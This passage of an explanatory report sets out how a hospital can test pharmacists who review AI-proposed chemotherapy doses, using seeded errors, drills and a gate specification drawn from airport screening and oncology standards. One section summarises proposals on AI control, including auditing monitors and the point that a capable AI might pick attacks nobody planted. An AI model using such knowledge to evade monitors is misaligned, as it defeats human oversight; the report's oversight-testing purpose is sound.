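| Wrong proposals approved | 6 | about 19.5 |
| Approval rate | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The approval rate also depends on the AI system's error rate. If an update cut that error rate from 2% to 0.5%, the careful pharmacist would approve 98.7% while working exactly as before.

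A reviewer's rejection rate can still show that they aren't reviewing at all. Ghanem recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule a system with how often it is wrong. Each of the hospital's pharmacists reviews about 557 doses a quarter, of which about 26 are wrong, so a pharmacist who rejected nothing must have approved all the wrong ones. But a plausible rate doesn't show that a reviewer catches errors, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a planted dangerous command.

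### Two rates and the data they need

The hospital needs two figures:

catch rate = wrong proposals rejected / all wrong proposals

false rejection rate = correct proposals rejected / all correct proposals

Ordinary records are enough to measure the false rejection rate, as long as someone finds out whether each rejected dose was wrong. The eight pharmacists together reject about 270 doses a quarter. Checking those doses would measure a false rejection rate of about 3% to within half a percentage point.

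The catch rate is much harder to measure, because the hospital has to know about the wrong doses that its pharmacists approved. Incident reports leave most of them out. If pharmacists reject 14 wrong doses and approve six, and staff later notice one of the six, the catch rate will look like 14 out of 15, or 93%, when it is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

### Seeding errors

A seeded error is a wrong proposal that the hospital inserts on purpose to test whether reviewers catch it. The hospital knows the right answer because it made the error, and it blocks the proposal from being carried out.

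A test coordinator from outside the cancer clinic starts with a past patient's file, changes the name and dates, and adds a realistic mistake, such as a dose based on an old kidney test. A second pharmacist confirms that the proposal is wrong and that the file contains enough evidence to show this.

Some seeded errors should be omissions, which can be harder to find than wrong figures. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. The human breast-screening readers who missed cancers that the AI hadn't marked had a similar weakness.

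The coordinator should test the gate with both errors the AI system has made and errors people have invented. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on errors seeded independently of it. If pharmacists miss 45% of the system's errors and 30% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 1.5, which suggests that they share the system's blind spots or that its proposals mislead them. A ratio near 1 suggests that they fail independently of the system.

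The label printer and the system that controls drug mixing should each block a seeded dose, so that if one fails, the other still stops it. Because the patient is fictitious, a label printed by mistake would not match any real patient's wristband. Before the first live test, the coordinator approves a seeded dose herself and confirms that both systems block it.

The seeded proposal then joins the ordinary queue at a random time during working hours. The pharmacists know that the hospital runs such tests but not when. If a pharmacist puts the dose on hold to phone the ward, the software ends the test and records a query. The hospital should count queries separately from catches, because a nurse's answer might have reassured the pharmacist.

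As soon as the pharmacist approves or rejects the dose, the software shows her that it was a test and what was wrong with it. If she missed the error, she learns immediately that no patient was in danger.

### How many seeded errors are enough

The usual formula for the number of cases is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected catch rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01, or about 81. If pharmacists caught 57 of 81 seeded errors, their true rate would probably be between 60% and 80%. Halving the margin to five points would take about 323 seeded errors.

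Seeding one error a day would give the hospital its 81 cases in just under three months and add six and a half minutes to the daily workload. Those cases would measure the eight pharmacists as a team. Measuring each pharmacist as precisely would take 648 cases, or about 21 months at the same rate.

Each pharmacist sees only about 11 seeded errors a quarter. A pharmacist whose true catch rate is 70% has an 8% chance of catching five or fewer. Among eight such pharmacists, at least one would score that low in about half of all quarters, so the hospital shouldn't discipline anyone for it. But if a pharmacist catches three or fewer, the hospital should find out what went wrong, because someone with a 70% catch rate would score that low less than once in 200 quarters.

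### False bombs at airports

Airports have seeded errors for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image, so the test doesn't replace the real check.

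The European Union's aviation security rules, as adopted in 2015, forbid any sign that a false image is coming. The system must tell the screener afterwards whether she found or missed the image, and store her results for at least a year. Only authorised people may manage the system. If it shows complete scans of bags that don't exist, its library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same scan twice in 12 months.

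The best evidence on whether projection scores predict detection of real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher projection scores did better in the covert tests, with the odds of finding the real item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in score.

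However, the scores overstated performance. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. The researchers also couldn't calculate false alarm rates, because the system counted all rejected bags together, including those with too much liquid.

Buser and colleagues also worked out how many projections it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has:

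new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 projections gave a reliability of 0.7. By this formula, 200 projections would give about 0.82, above the minimum of 0.8 that the researchers recommend when a score affects someone's job. The average screener saw 345 projections in six months. If the hospital's pharmacists differed as much as the screeners did, 11 seeded errors a quarter would give a reliability of only about 0.2.

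It is less clear whether projection makes screeners better at finding real threats. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained officers miss rare threats too. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers looked through five sets of bags, did better on the one set in which threats were common, and kept some of that improvement when threats became rare again. Projecting threats onto 1% to 4% of bags exposes screeners to far fewer threats than that set did. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

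The hospital should therefore seed errors to measure how well its gate catches them, and should not expect them to make reviewers more attentive. Seeding one error a day would raise the share of reviewed proposals that are wrong only from about 4.7% to 6.6%.

### Other checks on the gate

Seeded errors test reviewers on mistakes that somebody thought of, so the hospital needs other checks as well.

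| Check | A bad result | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review of approved doses | The outside pharmacist finds a kind of error nobody has seeded | Add it to the seeded errors, and add the missing evidence to the review file |
| Review times | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows | Bring in the second pharmacist earlier or lengthen the hold |
| Outcomes after rejections | Most rejected doses turn out to be correct | Find out what in the file raises false suspicion |
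| Halt drill | Doses leave the pharmacy after someone has stopped the AI system | Make the halt cover printing and mixing too |
| Expiry drill | A nurse can scan a dose whose approval has ended | Repair the final check and look for real doses that slipped through |
| Retest after a model change | Pharmacists miss more of the new version's errors | Go back to the old version until they have retrained |

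Blind re-review can't replace seeding, because it finds too few errors to estimate a rate. The outside pharmacist who reviews 40 past proposals a month would come across about seven wrongly approved doses a year. If she caught 60% of them, she would find four. Any of those four could still reveal a danger that nobody had considered.

The software's record of review times is useful mainly for finding reviews that were too short. If a fifth of the approvals took under a minute, the pharmacists can't have read those files. A six-minute review time is much weaker evidence that the pharmacist did read the file, since their mind may have wandered.

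Reviewers can also get faster without getting more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new screen for checking the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. People found errors faster with the screen and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A hospital that judged a new review file only by its pharmacists' speed or confidence could therefore call the file a success even if their decisions were no more accurate.

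After a rejection, the hospital should record whether the oncologist changed the dose, how long the patient waited and what happened to her. A busy oncologist may accept a rejection to save time, so a changed dose doesn't prove that the pharmacist was right. Another pharmacist should therefore decide which rejections were correct.

For the halt drill, the coordinator asks whoever is on duty to stop the AI system and times how long it takes until nothing more can go out. By Ghanem's standard, a halt must work before the harm would occur. If a dose can reach a patient 40 minutes after approval, a halt that takes an hour has failed. The hospital should run the drill in the quiet early afternoon, so that it delays few patients.

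The expiry drill uses a fictitious patient again. The coordinator approves a dose, files a new kidney result and tries to scan the bag. She then repeats the test with the laboratory link switched off. The software should block the dose both times.

Ghanem recommends measuring the catch rate again whenever either the AI system or the software that checks it changes. The seeded errors have to change too, because otherwise the hospital would be testing its pharmacists on the old version's mistakes. The hospital can run the new version on past cases and seed the errors that version makes. With 81 seeded errors before the update and 81 after it, the hospital could reliably detect only a fall in the catch rate of about 20 percentage points or more.

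### Recent proposals for measuring oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, argues that human oversight of AI needs ways to evaluate its effectiveness. It says effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseers can identify them and whether their interventions work. Seeded errors test the first two together, and a halt drill tests the third.

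*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) applies the idea to the companies that develop the most advanced AI, where AI monitors already do most of the checking of AI research work. It proposes that companies disclose what share of planted flaws gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They would also disclose the time from an AI agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix.

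The combined share matters most to the public, but it can hide a decline in how well human reviewers catch flaws. Suppose the monitors stop 95% of flaws. If people catch 70% of the rest, 1.5% of all flaws get through. If people catch only 10%, 4.5% get through. Both figures look small, but in the second case the reviewers would provide little protection if the monitors failed. Companies should also publish the human catch rate on flaws that no monitor has screened. The same proposal treats a low rate as a warning sign.

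*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests testing human auditors in AI control, a field that looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they might be trying to cause harm. Some control methods use a weaker, trusted model to choose which outputs people audit, and assume that an audit will reveal an attack. Researchers already create attacks to test these methods, so they could plant the same attacks among the outputs that auditors see and measure how many the auditors find. Repeating the test would show whether the auditors' ability was fading. The test would cover only the kinds of attack that researchers had planted, and a capable AI system might choose another kind.

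### Objections to seeding

The most serious objection is that a seeded overdose might reach a patient. The block makes this very unlikely, but a hospital whose software can't enforce the block in two separate places shouldn't seed errors in the live queue. It could instead test pharmacists on past cases outside the queue, though the results will probably overstate how well they catch errors in normal work, because they'll know they're being tested.

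Seeding also takes pharmacists' time away from real patients. The coordinator should stop it during an emergency, but not just because the pharmacists are busy, since the hospital also needs to know how they perform under a heavy workload.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images as the average approaches 90%.

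Visible flaws in fake threats may raise detection rates less than placing the threats in simple bags does. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on projected threats from a real airport. In about one image in six, the threat was easier to find because it lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it. Without this flaw, the overall detection rate would have been about one percentage point lower, whereas leaving out the images of simple, uncluttered bags lowered it by about ten points. The hospital should likewise plant most of its errors in the files of patients with several illnesses and long drug lists. To check for giveaways, it can occasionally ask pharmacists whether they think a proposal is a test before the software tells them.

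A pharmacist who guesses that a dose is a test does no harm if she still rejects it. But if she assumes a real overdose is a test, she may not warn the oncologist. Reviewers should therefore treat every proposal as real until the software identifies it as a test.

Once people's pay depends on a score, they will find ways to raise it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their projection results, according to Buser and colleagues. A pharmacist paid by her catch rate could reach 100% by rejecting everything, so the hospital should always report the false rejection rate alongside it. A poor result should lead to practice and a new test, and shouldn't affect her pay.

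Managers also have a motive to make the tests easy. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested its airport screeners. In 2015, the TSA found that earlier results from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably higher than the screeners' true performance. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests. Airports also failed to submit complete projection results in every year GAO examined, from 2009 to 2014, and the TSA did no national analysis of the results it had.

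The hospital's coordinator should report to someone who doesn't run the cancer clinic or the pharmacy, and keep the seeded errors secret from both. She should publish the number of tests planned alongside the number completed, so that nobody can leave out a month of poor results unnoticed.

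## A complete specification for one gate

The hospital can take some of the rules for its strictest gate, the one for first doses, from the standards that health services publish for checking chemotherapy. Most of these standards make sense whether a doctor or an AI system worked out the dose.

### What published standards require

The Scottish Government's *Revised Guidance for the Safe Delivery of Systemic Anti Cancer Therapy* (2025) requires a trained pharmacist or pharmacy technician to verify every first-round prescription before it leaves the pharmacy. They check, for example, that the treatment matches the plan in the patient's record, that the patient has signed a consent form and that the dose suits their kidneys. Later rounds can have fewer checks if the treatment has passed a national risk assessment. The hospital's sorting rule is similar, but it also takes into account each patient's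 latest results.

A pharmacist must verify every drug that staff prepare or dispense through Ireland's national cancer software, according to the National Cancer Control Programme's *NCIS Guide Pharmacist Verification* (2025). NHS England's *Systemic anti cancer treatment management policy adult patients* (2018) allows only a consultant to prescribe and approve the first round of treatment.

BC Cancer's *Cancer Drug Order Assessment* (2025), a guide for pharmacists in British Columbia, accepts blood tests up to four weeks old for a first round. For later rounds it suggests a limit of 24 or 96 hours, depending on the length of the round, unless the treatment protocol sets its own limit. A three-week-old kidney test is therefore in date for a first dose, even if a newer result contradicts it. The hospital needs a rule that the newest result counts, as well as an age limit. BC Cancer's pharmacists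 must also contact the prescriber if their own calculation differs from the ordered dose by more than 5%, or 10% for some antibody drugs.

*Antineoplastic Therapy Administration Safety Standards for Adult and Pediatric Oncology* (2024), from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), requires the patient's record to state which changes in test results prompt staff to recalculate the dose, and how long the order is valid. ASCO accepts a spoken order to hold or stop chemotherapy, but not to start it. BC Cancer has a similar rule, and so does the Clinical Excellence Commission's *Anticancer medicines*, a mandatory standard in New South Wales, Australia.

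The strictest rules on qualifications cover intrathecal chemotherapy, which doctors inject into the fluid around the spinal cord, where the wrong drug can kill. According to the Royal Marsden Manual's *Administration of systemic anticancer therapies*, only people named on a register may prescribe, dispense, check or give it, and their certificates expire every year. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2024) updates its register monthly. For ordinary chemotherapy, British pharmacists can earn a "verification passport" in a particular field, such as adult solid tumours or adult blood cancers (RM Partners, *BOPA launches updated SACT verification passport*, 2023).

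None of these standards appears to set a minimum time for a check or to require hospitals to test pharmacists with seeded errors, so the invented hospital has to supply those entries itself.

### The hospital's table

The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Implementation checklist High Risk Medicines Standard Anticancer medicines* turns its standard into numbered items that a hospital can mark as met or not. The table below does the same for the first-dose gate. The hospital's medicines committee approved it, and no voting member is responsible for the cancer clinic's waiting times. The limits are invented, except for the 5% margin, which comes from BC Cancer.

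| Entry | Requirement | An auditor finds it broken if |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals covered | The first dose of every new or changed treatment, and the next dose after an emergency release. A consultant proposes it | The pharmacy released one without two approvals or an emergency release |
| Reviewer and deputy | The pharmacist named on the rota. If she hasn't opened the file in 30 minutes, the next qualified pharmacist on the rota takes over | A file waited longer and the software alerted nobody |
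| Qualification and lapse date | Valid for solid tumours or blood cancers. Tests lapse after 12 months, practice requirements at the end of each quarter, and the AI test also when the system changes significantly | Anyone approved a dose after a lapse date or outside her field |
| Review file | First the dated results, everything staff added after the AI system read the record, the treatment plan and the consent form. After she records her own figure, the proposal, alternatives, evidence against, error rate and cost of delay | A saved file lacks an item, or the proposal opened first |
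| Minimum time | Six minutes on the rota for each review, with no other duties. The test coordinator investigates any approval that took under a minute | The rota allows less, or nobody investigated a fast approval |
| Excluded reviewers | Anyone who proposed, calculated, edited or suggested the dose or helped choose the treatment, and anyone whose pay, rota or appraisal the clinic controls | Records show the same person in both roles, or clinic control |
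| Second reviewer | Another qualified pharmacist receives the file at the same time and phones the ward first. Neither sees the other's answer until both have decided, and both must approve | Either opened the other's answer early, or the log shows no call |
| Effect of rejection | The software prints no label. If the reviewer's dose differs from the proposal by more than 5%, she can't approve it until she and the oncologist have found out why | A label exists for a rejected dose, or an approval has an unexplained difference |
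| Route for disagreement | The objector names something staff can check. If that doesn't settle it, a third qualified pharmacist decides in writing within two hours | Anyone else released the dose, or the reasons are missing |
| Emergency approver | Only if waiting would probably kill or permanently harm the patient: any qualified pharmacist by phone; after 10 minutes, the senior intensive care doctor; after 20, the proposing consultant alone | The release has no written reason, skipped a step or covered more than one dose |
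| Expiry | Ordinary approvals end at midnight, or when a new result arrives that affects the dose. Emergency releases end after an hour if nobody has started the dose. A second consultant must confirm the treatment within 12 hours | A nurse could scan a dose after its approval ended, or a further dose went ahead unconfirmed |
| Records | For ten years, the file as each reviewer saw it, her answer, the reasons, the times and any calls about the dose | An item is missing for a dose the auditor picks at random |
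| Tests | Each quarter, at least 20 seeded first doses, an expiry drill and a halt drill | The coordinator's log shows fewer |

The specification lapses on 30 September 2027 unless the committee renews it. If it lapses, the AI system stops proposing first doses and oncologists calculate them without it. English hospitals already have a similar duty for intrathecal chemotherapy. According to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing an intrathecal chemotherapy service*, their chief executives must ensure an annual review of the service and its risks.

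### Ten in the morning: an outdated kidney result

A man is due to start carboplatin for a solid tumour. At 09:40, after the AI system has read his record, a clerk scans in a letter from his family doctor reporting a new filtration rate of 50. At 10:00, his oncologist puts forward the system's dose of 525 mg, which is based on a rate of 80 from three weeks ago. The new rate would make the right dose 375 mg.

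Two pharmacists receive the file. The first sees an in-date kidney test and an entry marked "letter, family doctor", which she takes for a routine referral. The software would have made her open a new laboratory result, but it can't read a scanned letter. She enters a rate of 80, sees that the proposal matches, and approves it at 10:11.

The second pharmacist phones the ward before she opens the file. The nurse mentions that the man has been taking ibuprofen for his back and that his family doctor repeated his blood tests on Monday. The pharmacist finds the letter, enters 50 and rejects the dose at 10:16. Her colleague's approval has no effect on its own, so the pharmacy does not prepare the dose.

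The oncologist phones her four minutes later. He says the patient is already in the chair, the old test is within four weeks, another pharmacist has approved the dose, and the family doctor's laboratory may measure creatinine differently. Only the last point is about whether 525 mg is safe, and staff can check it. She asks for a new test in the hospital's own laboratory, without telling him the dose she worked out. He could ask a third pharmacist to decide, but the test will probably be quicker.

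It gives a rate of 52 at 11:30. The oncologist proposes 385 mg, and both pharmacists review the proposal from the beginning and approve it by 11:50. The patient starts about an hour and forty minutes later than he would have with one reviewer. The committee decided to put the second review ahead of speed here when it approved the table, after the oncologists advised that most first doses can wait a day. If the oncologist could settle the question on the phone, the answer would depend on how persistent he was.

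Independence also conflicted with knowledge of the patient. The pharmacist who knew this man best had sat in the meeting that chose carboplatin for him, so the table excluded her as a reviewer. The committee put independence first because someone who helped choose a treatment may find it hard to doubt, and reviewers who don't know the patient can ask about him. It lets them question the pharmacist or anyone else about him, but they may not discuss the dose until they have recorded their own figures.

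Afterwards, the hospital changes the software so that pharmacists have to open every new document, and the coordinator adds an unopened letter to the seeded errors.

### Two in the morning: one doctor available

The man with acute leukaemia needs treatment before his lungs fail. His haematologist is the only doctor in the building qualified to prescribe chemotherapy. The AI system proposes cytarabine, which a nurse would give as an infusion over 24 hours.

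| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The haematologist presses the emergency button. She writes that he may die before eight and that the capsules pharmacists have approved in advance for this illness would act too slowly. The software phones every pharmacist qualified in blood cancers |
| 02:10 | Nobody has answered, so the software calls the senior intensive care doctor, who is resuscitating another patient |
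| 02:20 | The haematologist may now release one day's dose alone. Ordinary software confirms that it uses the newest results and is below a fixed limit, and a cabinet unlocks one ready-made bag |
| 02:45 | A nurse checks the patient's identity and the bag, and starts the infusion |
| 08:00 | The first pharmacist on duty reviews the running infusion before anything else. The software asks a second haematologist to confirm the treatment |
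| 14:20 | The deadline for the second haematologist |
| 02:45 the next day | The bag runs out, and another needs ordinary approval |

This time, both pharmacists' reviews are skipped to save time. If the haematologist is right about the patient's lungs, a 2% chance of a serious dosing error is much less dangerous than six hours without treatment. There is also no independent approval, because she approves her own proposal. The committee accepted both risks in advance, but only for one dose. The cabinet holds only one bag, so she can't take a second dose from it even if she misunderstands the rule.

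The infusion keeps running during the pharmacist's review at eight, although the emergency authority has ended, because avoiding an interruption to a bag that is already running takes priority over enforcing the time limit.

Suppose the second haematologist hasn't replied by 14:20. The first can't renew her own release, so the medical director has to find another consultant, by video from a partner hospital if necessary. Two pharmacists can meanwhile review the next bag, but it stays on hold until a consultant confirms the treatment. The hospital has more than 12 hours to find a consultant or transfer the patient. If it does neither, the gap in treatment could hurt him. The committee accepted that risk because otherwise one doctor could run a whole course of chemotherapy on her own approval.

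Within five working days, the head of pharmacy and a doctor from outside the cancer clinic judge whether the release was reasonable at the time.

Some real hospitals couldn't use the last two steps of this emergency procedure. The Scottish Government allows emergency treatment before the specialists' meeting, as long as the specialists discuss it afterwards, but its rule on verifying first rounds has no exception for emergencies. The Clinical Excellence Commission wants planned night-time treatment verified during the day, and requires accredited, experienced clinicians for the rare urgent case. Such clinicians can be hard to find at night. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust warns in its policy on an antidote for leaked chemotherapy that it can't guarantee a suitably skilled pharmacist outside working hours. The invented hospital should therefore put one of its pharmacists qualified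 in blood cancers on call each night, so that the doctor-only steps are rarely needed.

### What a small organisation can drop

A clinic with two pharmacists and ten chemotherapy doses a week can't follow the whole table. Each pharmacist would do about 65 reviews a quarter, fewer than the 100 the hospital requires to keep a qualification current. Its pharmacists could do some reviews for a larger hospital, or the clinic could send its own proposals there. The Scottish Government's guidance allows a specialist centre to prescribe, verify and prepare treatment that a patient receives closer to home. ASCO allows staff to do its required checks over approved video technology.

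The clinic can also drop the special software. It can use a paper file with the results on the first page and the proposal in a sealed envelope, and the pharmacy can refuse to prepare anything without a signed form. The clinic doesn't need its own test coordinator either. If it seeded one error a fortnight, it would have 26 after a year, enough to estimate the catch rate only to within about 18 percentage points. Three clinics that shared a coordinator and pooled their results could estimate it to within about 10 points, though the pooled figure could hide a low catch rate at one clinic.

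The gate may not need two professionals at the bedside for low-risk treatments. Scotland lets a single nurse check some approved treatments, and a patient treated at home can act as the second checker. A patient can confirm her name and the drug she expects, but she probably can't tell whether a filtration rate is out of date, so her check can't replace the pharmacist's.

The clinic has to keep everything that stops one person from acting alone on old information:

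- The dose stays on hold until a qualified person other than the proposer approves it.
- That person sees the newest results and can reject the dose without the proposer's permission.
- Every approval and emergency power has an end.
- Someone records each decision and tests the gate with known errors.

The second reviewer is harder to do without. If the clinic can't find one even by video, it can give first doses of its lower-risk treatments with one reviewer and more time, and refer patients who need the higher-risk ones elsewhere.

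Right Decisions' *Parenteral systemic anti-cancer therapies (SACT) out of hours policy*, from the Scottish health service, normally closes the gate at night and makes patients wait until the next working morning. If the delay would harm the patient, the on-call pharmacist may be able to supply ready-filled syringes of three named drugs. The patient's consultant has to give the injection, because no nurse with the right training works at night, but the consultant still has to get the drug through another person.
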